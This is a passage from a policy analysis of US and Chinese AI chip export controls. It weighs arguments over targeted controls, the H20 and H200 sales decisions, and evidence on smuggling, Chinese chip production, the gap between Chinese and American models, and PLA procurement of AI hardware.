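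Bromley and Maletta argue that China and the United States are already eroding the trust governments need before they will share sensitive information. China has imposed some controls suddenly and withdrawn them quickly without clear technical reasons, and the United States has used controls to win trade concessions. Controls written outside the regimes also skip the technical review in which other countries' experts test a proposed limit. When BIS set its January 2026 threshold just above the performance of AMD's MI325X, it did not have to persuade anyone abroad that the number had a military basis. Controls linked to trade talks also add to licensing officers' work, leaving them less time and attention for the most sensitive exports.

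This argument is stronger against coercion than against targeting. According to SIPRI, the Biden administration aimed its chip controls at China but limited them to national security objectives and supported the regimes. Most examples of lost trust come from later, when the United States and China used controls as leverage. Bromley and Maletta also call Russia's vetoes arguably the most significant challenge to the regimes, and chip controls on China did not cause those vetoes. They name no country that has dropped the common lists in protest. The loss of legitimacy is therefore still mostly a prediction, though governments take it seriously. Australian officials, academics and companies discussed it at a workshop in Canberra in September, according to SIPRI (2026).

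### China's complaint about a "new COCOM"

China's foreign ministry made the argument more sharply in 2022, writing that "certain countries are trying to remodel existing regimes into a new COCOM", according to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. The ministry cited the Wassenaar commitment not to be directed against any state, and criticised the regimes for a lack of inclusiveness and transparency. In a white paper on export controls, reproduced in China Daily's *China's Export Controls*, the Chinese government favoured a dialogue under the UN General Assembly on the peaceful use of technology, along with more exchange between regime members and other countries.

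Some Americans do want a new CoCom, and a Jamestown Foundation commentary calls for one by name, with effective enforcement. But the complaint is less convincing when applied to the existing regimes, because using Wassenaar against China would need Russia's consent and the best-known proposals are for a separate body. In 2022 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, for example, Emily Weinstein recommended a new regime to complement the existing four.

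China's own controls also go far beyond the lists that the regimes have agreed, as SIPRI points out, and other states have complained that China has not adequately explained them. Svetlicinii and Wen write in *China's Export Control of Dual Use Items* (2026) that the Chinese rules also lack clear thresholds for when they apply to foreign transactions. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed restricting or banning exports of 40 more technologies, 23 of them related to AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

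Official explanations can be hard to reconcile. When China barred dual-use exports to 14 European entities in July, its commerce ministry cited non-proliferation obligations, while a spokesperson called the ban a response to EU sanctions (Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026)).

China's conduct doesn't make its complaint about the United States false. That conduct may support SIPRI's warning that coercive controls encourage other states to copy them. According to a report from the China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch research network on China, Beijing has been building its system gradually in response to what it saw as American use of economic dependence as a weapon.

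The Chinese case also shows that country-neutral wording is not enough to make a control acceptable to other governments. The rare earth controls that China introduced in April 2025 applied to exports to every country, according to CSIS, although Beijing adopted them in response to US tariffs. Their wording was more neutral than that of the US chip rules. Whatever its wording, a control may need a purpose that other governments accept and a technical basis that they can examine. A control that names one state could therefore be widely acceptable if it met those conditions. CSIS's researchers, who are harsh critics of recent US policy, still call targeted controls on Iran vital.

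### How supporters of targeted controls reply

Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, and Emily Weinstein offer perhaps the best reply. In *COCOM's daughter?*, they accept that the four regimes exist to control weapons and the items needed to make them, and propose a new regime for other strategic aims that allies share. They cite the coordinated controls on Russia and Belarus as proof that allies can act together for such aims. The old regimes could then keep their country-neutral lists, and governments would have no reason to use them to pursue a rivalry with China.

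This would answer much of SIPRI's concern if the two systems stayed separate in practice, which might be difficult because many of the same ministries and licensing officers would run both. A new regime would also need "a shared problem", the first requirement in CSIS's *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime*, but suppliers still disagree about how large a problem China is.

Supporters of targeted controls can also reply that a neutral list may only hide the target. If the Netherlands lists an advanced lithography machine for all destinations but refuses licences only for China, Chinese officials will still see that the control is aimed at China. Naming China at least lets companies and legislators see the policy and debate it. A government can also defend a targeted refusal by citing the "serious concern" clause in Wassenaar's founding document.

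Controls that name no country let an authority approve a low-risk sale, or change its policy as conditions change, without amending the law. They also cover buyers in third countries who might pass the item on.

### Whether China applied to join Wassenaar

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. Bromley and Maletta want members to review China's application to Wassenaar. They write that China also applied to the Australia Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in the 2000s, and that all three applications stalled because members still worried about its record on proliferation and China then lost interest. An earlier SIPRI paper, from April 2026, also reports that China "sought membership of the other regimes".

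A diplomatic source in Vienna disagrees, and told the South China Morning Post, in an article carried by The Star, that China has "never actually applied for membership in the Wassenaar Arrangement". The same article confirms that China applied to the MTCR in 2004 and did not get in. It also cites a 2015 report by the non-governmental organisation Saferworld, which found that Chinese policy elites thought an application to Wassenaar unlikely until the MTCR admitted China. This suggests that no application was pending at the time.

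The evidence therefore slightly favours the diplomat's account, but the source is anonymous and neither side has produced a document. China and the Arrangement held five rounds of talks in the 2000s, the last in 2008. SIPRI's researchers may be counting an expression of interest during that period as an application.

### What membership would give China

As a member, China could veto additions to the control lists, removals from them and the admission of new applicants. It would probably reject an entry on AI chips that it saw as aimed at its own industry. Russia already blocks such entries, so China's veto might change little at first, but China could continue to block them if Russia's policy changed.

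Like Russia, China could also learn from the technical discussions what other members consider militarily important. Members report dual-use transfers and refusals involving countries outside the Arrangement. If China joined, the Netherlands might no longer have to report refusing to supply a Chinese factory, and Japan could hear less about sales its partners had refused.

Membership would not entitle Chinese companies to buy anything. Each member would decide for itself which exports to allow, so the United States could keep refusing Blackwell chips to China.

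The other members would benefit mainly because China is a supplier. It now makes semiconductors and components for quantum computers, and the more it can export, the less a control agreed without it achieves. But Bromley and Maletta admit that China may not give up coercive controls now that it has discovered how much power they give it.

Supporters of targeted controls can make a strong reply by pointing to Russia, which joined as a founding member in the hope of a cooperative relationship and now obstructs the lists. Members cannot expel a state that turns hostile, so admitting China would mean relying on its future conduct with almost no way to reverse the decision. All 42 members, including the United States and Japan, would also have to agree to admit it.

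Members could get some of the benefit at much lower risk through technical talks. According to the diplomatic source, China already attends regular briefings. Regular meetings between Chinese licensing officials and Wassenaar experts could help align the lists without giving China a vote.

### The case for selling more chips

The commercial objection to targeted controls is that they could weaken the American lead in AI. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang has also argued that restrictions could give Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, a protected home market (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*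 (2026)).

Much of the argument concerns software. AI developers usually program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, the company's own programming tools. A Chinese company that has built its models with CUDA would have to rewrite and retest much of its code to move to Huawei's chips, so it has a reason to keep buying from Nvidia. If it can't buy from Nvidia, it has to do that work once, and its engineers then start improving the tools for Huawei's chips. Those improvements make the chips easier for other companies to use, including companies outside China.

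Some US officials have reasoned similarly. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) names David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, as an influence on the policy of spreading American technology and strengthening CUDA's position. According to the paper, the policy aims for a middle course with China because a complete cutoff could speed up Chinese substitutes, while limits on volume and performance might keep Chinese companies dependent and a step behind.

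Chipmakers add that foreign sales pay for research on the next generation of chips. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on rented computing power could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News.

Researchers outside the chip industry have found some support for the claim that denying China technology encourages it to develop substitutes. CSIS found that US controls brought together Chinese companies and research bodies that had previously been less committed to replacing American technology. When the United States briefly restricted exports of chip design software in 2025, Beijing moved funding to Chinese developers of such software. The restriction ended within weeks, but China still saw an urgent need for substitutes. CSIS also notes that China had long wanted to reduce its dependence on American technology,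 so the controls accelerated an existing policy.

### US policy on the H20 and H200

US policy since 2025 has tested this argument. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20, but two months later it agreed to grant licences as part of a trade truce with China. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed sales in China.

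President Trump went further after a summit with Xi Jinping later that year and said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS changed its licensing policy in January 2026, with conditions that included a ban on military use, third-party testing, and a cap on sales to China equal to 50 per cent of US sales. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they had to enter the United States, where the government charged a 25 per cent tariff, before going on to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains the route.

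The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, reportedly pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

Beijing then became the main obstacle. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July. The first substantial deliveries followed in August, when China began to issue import licences case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, and that China required buyers to keep most of them outside the mainland.

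Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending 25 October. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, it would have raised about $600 million. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by early November, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

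On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper data-centre chips to China. The halt presumably also covers the H20, which belongs to the same generation. Kress gave no reason and, AsiaOne reports, did not say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang had resigned a few days earlier over ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and returned on 23 November (Nolan 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). The January licensing policy apparently remains in force, but in early December no H200s were going to China under it.

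The policy had become hard to reconcile with other US rules. The November rule lets a data centre rent up to a set number of H200s to Chinese companies before its chip supplier needs a licence. Each of the larger Chinese buyers had already received about 13 times that number with US approval.

### What supporters of tighter controls reply

Beijing's conduct is the strongest evidence against the case for selling more chips to China. The plan to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips assumed that they would be free to buy them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better Nvidia ones. If China limits imports that Washington permits, American sales policy has less influence than Huang suggests over how quickly Chinese chips replace American ones. A defender of sales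 could answer that earlier US restrictions made Beijing distrust American supply. That is plausible, but if so, relaxing the controls now may not restore the old dependence.

Dependence gives Washington leverage over Chinese companies only if Washington might one day cut them off. A company that expects to be cut off has good reason to prepare, and it can use the chips to train models in the meantime. The United States may therefore be able to use this leverage only once.

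The argument about research funding depends on how strong demand is outside China. Kress told investors that orders for newer chips would keep the loss of Chinese sales from hurting Nvidia's overall revenue. Chinese revenue would matter more if demand for AI chips fell. As long as Nvidia can sell nearly every advanced chip it makes, some of its sales to China delay deliveries to buyers elsewhere. In 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to meet American demand before exporting their most powerful products. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it, with White House support, and Congress dropped it from that year's defence bill (The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026)).

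Critics of the January policy also doubt that its conditions can work. Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, argued that BIS can hardly verify how a Chinese buyer uses its chips, so sales could speed up military modernisation despite a ban on military use. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security warned that exporting all the newly eligible chips could narrow the American lead. Fudan University reports both criticisms. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes selling China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment at all, according to EconoTimes. Like Huang, Amodei has a commercial interest, but his favours restrictions because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

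Few legislators now publicly defend the sales. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the Republican chair, Tim Scott, said the door to advanced chips for China should be "slammed shut", and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting profits ahead of national security (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But the AI Overwatch Act's ban on Blackwell-class chips would apparently still allow H200 sales.

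### The American AI Exports Program

The argument for sales is easier to defend for countries other than China. An executive order of July 2025 made it US policy to promote exports of the whole American "AI technology stack", and in March 2026 the Commerce Department invited companies to take part in the resulting American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies led by US industry had 90 days from 1 April to submit proposals.

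According to Fudan University, a full package combines AI hardware, data-centre storage, models, cybersecurity and applications. The Commerce Department accepts standing consortia, which must be able to supply every layer at any time, and groups formed for a particular deal, which supply only the layers the buyer needs. Smaller companies can join the second kind more easily.

A government in South-East Asia, for example, could buy a complete national system from one American group instead of negotiating with a chipmaker, a cloud company and a model developer separately. Its universities and companies would then learn to use American tools, and a Chinese supplier would find it harder to replace those tools later.

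Supporters of targeted controls can accept most of this, since denying chips to China is compatible with selling them to friendly countries. But they worry about leakage to China through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, because a programme that rewards large exports gives companies little reason to look closely at who rents the computing power.

### Licences as bargaining chips

CSIS researchers criticise the H20 decision on different grounds. They write that the United States traditionally changed export controls only when the threat, the technology or an adversary's behaviour changed, and did not offer them in negotiations. In 2025 both the United States and China abandoned this restraint. After China restricted rare earth exports, Washington imposed controls on chip design software and on ethane, a plastics raw material with no clear connection to national security, and suspended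 licences for aviation equipment and machine tools. In June it agreed to lift these measures and allow H20 sales in exchange for Chinese licences to export rare earths.

The pattern repeated that September, when BIS extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. Weeks later it suspended the rule for a year in exchange for Chinese concessions. CSIS found that the administration then effectively paused any export control action that might affect China. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power ended that pause, at least in part. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that on the day BIS issued the rule, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce and Justice departments responded that Commerce had been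 investigating the company since 2024.

Bargaining of this kind makes it harder to recruit allies. If the Dutch government bans a sale at Washington's request and Washington then permits a similar American sale in return for rare earths, Dutch companies have lost orders for nothing. CSIS argues that allies now have reason to question how long a US control will last and what it is for.

Allies have also had reason to fear becoming targets. In March 2026 news organisations reported on a draft BIS rule that would have made the largest exports, those of more than 200,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, conditional on security assurances from the host government and investment in American AI. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, said the rule's global reach raised concerns that Washington wanted "negotiation leverage with allies" rather than security. The administration withdrew the draft that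 month, according to Fudan University.

A defender of the June 2025 deal could reply that rare earths also matter to security, because American weapons makers need them, and that allowing H20 sales was a modest concession. This reply has some merit if officials judged the H20 safe to sell regardless of the deal. But if they were right in April that it was too dangerous to export without close review, the magnet shortage in June did not reduce that danger.

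Supporters of targeted controls see such deals as a reason to put the main limits into law. Legislation would make US policy more credible to allies, but it would also slow updates to the controls when the technology changes.

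## Evidence on whether controls slow military AI in the target state

The dispute over targeted controls depends on a prediction about China's armed forces, but most of the evidence concerns Chinese data centres. For a refused licence to weaken an army, four things must happen. Fewer chips must reach the country, its developers must have less computing power as a result, their AI must be worse than it would otherwise have been, and this must weaken the forces that use it. Any of these steps can fail even if the previous one occurs. For example, a developer short of chips may find a way to train models with less computing power, and an army may have little use for the best models.

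### How many chips reach China

Researchers compare chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022. An H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100. The unit leaves out memory and software, so it understates how well the H20 runs models and probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips.

Legal imports were modest by this measure. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts Chinese imports of the H20 at almost $18 billion between the chip's launch in 2024 and April 2025, when the US began requiring a licence to export it. Those chips are equivalent to about 220,000 H100s.

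Smugglers probably brought in more. Epoch's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The group estimated this quantity in two ways and averaged the results:

- The first estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or to China. Epoch discounted these for false or failed cases and scaled them up for cases nobody detected, which gave a median of 530,000.
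- The second starts from the grey market inside China. Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each, and got a median of 700,000.

The two medians are close, but the first depends heavily on Epoch's guess that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted computing power. Epoch based that figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators caught 10 per cent of the trade, the same allegations would imply a total eight times as large as if they caught 80 per cent.

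Smuggling also seems to have grown quickly, from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The 2024 figure is compatible with an earlier estimate of around 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2025). CNAS estimated that these chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the training capacity China acquired that year. Customs records are also consistent with smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

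Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the controls raise buyers' costs even when they fail to stop a shipment.

### What China can make for itself

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, would make 1.5 million of them that year, up from 800,000 in 2025. Each chip is much weaker than Nvidia's newest products, so together they would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of the computing power Nvidia would ship. At the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty, the share reaches 6 per cent.

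The controls' effect is clearest in high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before then, and Epoch expects that stock to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use slower memory that Chinese factories can already make in quantity, and the remaining 510,000 or so depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign parts. If Huawei relied on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output might stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

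Huawei seems to have designed its current chip, the Ascend 950, around this shortage of fast memory. One version has slow memory and handles the stage in which a model processes a prompt, where memory speed matters less. Huawei keeps the fast memory for a second version.

Yield, the share of chips that come out of the factory working, is a further limit. Epoch gives no figure for it, but points out that Huawei shrank its processor dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres, probably to lose fewer of them to defects. In a common approximation, yield falls exponentially with the area A of the die and the density D of defects:

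Yield = e^(−D × A)

At a hypothetical density of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the larger die would have a yield of 26 per cent and the smaller one 45 per cent. SMIC, which makes most of the new dies, also lacks extreme ultraviolet machines. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the process Nvidia will use for its next chips.

These estimates were made from outside the factories, and Huawei's output could be well above or below them. But the gap with Nvidia is about 25-fold, so even quite large errors would not change the conclusion. The controls on tools and memory hold down Chinese production, at least for now. It is harder to say how much production would have grown without them, because Huawei would also have had less reason to make chips if its customers could have bought Nvidia's.

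### China's share of computing power

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and the share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Five American companies owned more than 70 per cent. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate for those is roughly 3 per cent of the world total, which would bring China's share to about 8 per cent.

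The same group has since used customs records to estimate where chips ended up, regardless of who owns them. It estimates that since 2022 about 10 per cent of AI computing power has gone to China, including chips made there, and 72 per cent to the United States. The two methods give fairly similar results. The gap between individual sites is even wider. Epoch estimates that Huawei's large data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

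The main weakness of these figures is that they are incomplete. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treated their numbers for China as lower bounds, because the numbers include only verified systems and Chinese data on computing are opaque. Ownership figures also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power unless suppliers have to identify their customers. The November 2026 rule now requires some customer identification, so figures on rented capacity may improve.

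China's stock of computing power has grown every year, though more slowly than the American one. Relative computing power probably matters more than the absolute amount in a race to build the best model, but an army that wants to run a particular program needs only enough chips to run it.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

In the most careful published measurement, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the US government's AI testing body, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by about eight months. DeepSeek V4 Pro was then the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested.

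CAISI treated models like students sitting an exam. It gave each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumed that the chance of success depends only on the difference:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then found the scores that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and plotted them against release dates. On CAISI's published scale, where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

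The benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained on. However, CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the answer.

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the British AI Security Institute and CAISI found the model well behind the leading American models at developing cyberattacks. CAISI based its cyber score on one benchmark of 41 tasks, so that result is less certain than the others. CAISI (2026) also placed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer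 Z.ai, behind the American frontier.

Some analysts express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of 6 per cent for June, down from 9 per cent in May, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 per cent in October. These percentages depend heavily on the test. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 scored 96 per cent on one mathematics contest and GPT-5.5 scored 99, so DeepSeek's score was 3 per cent lower. On a private test of software engineering they scored 44 and 78, so DeepSeek's score was 44 per cent lower. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, the gap between their scores has to shrink, whether or not the weaker model is catching up.

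Measuring the gap in months is also a problem because the result depends on the comparison chosen. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analyst can compare a Chinese model with the American model just above it, the one just below it, or a line fitted through all of them. Most of the evidence from 2026 is consistent with a lag of roughly six months to a year. Ahmed (2026) suggested in late November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, that the lag could reach nine months.

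### How much of the gap comes from chips

No one has reliably worked out how many of those months are due to the controls. Ahmed lists export controls as one cause, alongside China's still-maturing domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's output. These causes overlap, since a developer short of chips has more reason to distil.

The best direct evidence is about training AI models on Chinese chips. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes such difficulties partly to Huawei's software, which is less reliable than Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least a few years, but thinks they can train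 on domestic ones at extra cost.

That extra cost may be falling. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham examines whether this claim is technically plausible. If the claim is true, a shortage of American chips no longer rules out training a very large model.

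A rough calculation also suggests that chips do not explain everything. Suppose that leading developers use four times as much computing power each year, and that a country with a seventh of America's total can spend only a seventh as much on its best model. If nothing else mattered, its lag would be:

ln 7 ÷ ln 4 = 1.4 years, or about 17 months

The measured lag is about half the expected lag. Chinese developers may be using their chips more efficiently, distilling American models, renting chips abroad or concentrating what they have on fewer projects. The expected lag assumes fourfold growth, and faster growth would shorten it. But the gap in models looks smaller than the gap in hardware.

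The benchmarks may also miss the main effect of the controls, because they test a country's best model. A chip shortage may instead limit how many copies of a model its companies can run and how many experiments its researchers can do. For an army that wanted to use thousands of AI agents at once, that limit could matter more than a few months' delay.

### What military purchasing notices show

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes some of its requests to suppliers, which are the best public evidence on its use of AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used keyword searches and a language model to find and translate the requests, and read a large subset. The requests cover targeting aids, drone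 control, deepfakes and the detection of ships and submarines. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems.

Some notices specify American chips by name. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. In July 2025, for instance, one buyer wanted a server with Nvidia H20s for simulation. McFaul and Bresnick take these requests as evidence against Jensen Huang's argument that the PLA would not rely on American chips, but they say they cannot assess the scale of the PLA's use.

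WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) offers more numbers. The company, which sells data on Chinese businesses, analysed over 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 name a chip model:

| Nvidia chip | Records | US controls on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | Legal for about a year, until late 2023 |
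| H100 | 58 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | Restricted since late 2023 |

Some of the A100 records probably predate the controls, because Nvidia launched the chip in 2020, and many of the A800 purchases were legal. The H100 records are better evidence, because the United States restricted that chip at about the time it came out. WireScreen also found failed tenders and supplier shortages, and concluded that the controls had made it harder for the military to buy chips but had not stopped it from doing so.

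Other counts are small. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

The armed forces can also benefit from American chips indirectly, by using commercial Chinese models trained on them. McFaul and Bresnick cite requests for DeepSeek models to control groups of unmanned vehicles, assist cyberattacks and support propaganda. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of notices naming DeepSeek in six months of 2025. It also cites researchers at a Chinese army academy who wrote that DeepSeek's R1 model was too big for small autonomous platforms and that the more compact V3 sometimes gave unstable tactical advice.

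The PLA may also be moving to Chinese hardware. One large supplier of its DeepSeek systems builds mainly on Huawei processors. Cheung told Reuters that the tenders showed a shift towards such chips, but Reuters could not confirm this independently (Taipei Times, 2025).

### What share of purchases the notices cover

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much of the military's buying these notices represent. They exclude classified purchases, which presumably include the most important systems. Cheung and Lau report that the PLA's platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or some 4.5 million in six months. Dozens of notices about DeepSeek are roughly one in 100,000 of these, but that fraction means little because most of the others probably concern ordinary supplies.

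A request also does not show that the buyer received the product. CSET found over 9,000 AI-related requests over two years, and its *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related contract awards from the same period. If the two collections use similar definitions, fewer than a third of the requests led to a published award. The other buyers may have cancelled, failed to find a supplier or not announced the result. Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, reviewed patents and procurement records but could not establish whether suppliers had built all of the products.

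Probasco and colleagues write that the notices they used are no longer online, and they withhold citations because the documents are sensitive, so other researchers cannot check the translations or repeat the count. A fall in notices naming Nvidia would now be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the controls were working, that the PLA had switched to Huawei, or that it had stopped publishing them.

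The notices contain almost no evidence on the last link, from better AI to more capable forces. They show what officers wanted to try, but not whether a targeting aid worked in an exercise or whether a unit without one performed worse.

### Sixteen chips and a leading model

One of the requests that McFaul and Bresnick found, made by a PLA research laboratory in May 2025 for sixteen Nvidia H100s, is a useful test of what controls can stop. The laboratory wanted the chips to support modelling of electromagnetic and infrared signatures, using DeepSeek and Alibaba models with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters.

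Sixteen chips are ample for this. At 16 bits each parameter takes two bytes, so the larger model needs 140 gigabytes of memory, and two H100s have 160. The laboratory could also adapt the model to its own data. A standard estimate of the operations needed for training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. For a billion tokens of military text:

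6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. If the laboratory achieves 40 per cent of that speed, sixteen chips finish the job in about 18 hours.

The abandoned US control on model weights set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which is probably low for a leading model in late 2026. At the same efficiency, a developer would need about 32,500 H100s to train a model at that threshold in 90 days, which fits Epoch's statement that training leading models takes tens of thousands of chips. The laboratory's sixteen chips would need about 500 years.

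The developer therefore needs about 2,000 times as many chips as the laboratory, so a control could constrain the developer without constraining the laboratory. If enforcement had stopped 99 per cent of the smuggling Epoch estimates for 2025, the remaining 4,800 H100-equivalents would have met 15 per cent of the developer's needs but been enough for 300 orders like the laboratory's. The laboratory could also use legally imported H20s or Huawei's chips.

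Controls on quantity can thus hinder the training of leading models, provided that China cannot make or rent enough chips. They can do little to prevent modest military uses directly, but those uses can still depend on large-scale training. The laboratory, for example, wanted to run models that someone else had trained on a much larger cluster. If controls delay the next generation of Chinese models, military users will also have to wait, unless they can download an equally good open-weight model from another country.

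### Western parts in Russian weapons

The evidence on the last link is far more physical for Russia, because Ukraine can examine Russian weapons. *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), from the Royal United Services Institute in London, reported at least 450 different foreign-made components in 27 Russian military systems, most of them from American companies. By January 2024 the Kyiv School of Economics and a group of international experts had listed about 2,800 components. Companies based in countries that had sanctioned Russia made 95 per cent of them, and American companies alone made 72 per cent.

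The longer list doesn't show that Russia's dependence grew, since investigators had taken apart many more weapons by then. They also can't tell from wreckage when a part entered Russia, so trade data are better evidence of timing. The Kyiv researchers found that Russian imports of goods critical to the battlefield fell sharply after the invasion but then recovered, largely through third countries. In the first ten months of 2023, these imports were only about 10 per cent below the pre-sanctions level.

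The controls raised Russia's costs and caused delays, but they did not stop it from producing missiles and drones. This result is a poor guide to how controls would affect large AI systems, because most of the components were common chips with many sellers, but it is more relevant to AI in small weapons. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, used an Nvidia Jetson module to find targets on its own. Jetson modules are small computers sold for robots and cameras, and they perform far below the limits for advanced AI chips.

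### China without the controls

All of these figures describe China under the chip controls in place since 2022. Measuring the effect of the controls would require comparing these figures with what they would have been if the United States had never imposed controls, which nobody can observe.

Estimates of how much the controls reduced China's stock of AI chips depend heavily on the share of the world's stock it would have held without them. In Epoch's figures, if 660,000 H100-equivalents are about 3 per cent of the world's stock, the total at the end of 2025 was about 22 million. China had roughly 1.9 million of these, counting smuggled chips. It is defensible to assume that China would have held either 10 or 20 per cent without controls. At 10 per cent, the controls reduced China's stock by only 300,000 H100-equivalents, while at 20 per cent they reduced it by 2.5 million, about eight times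 as much.

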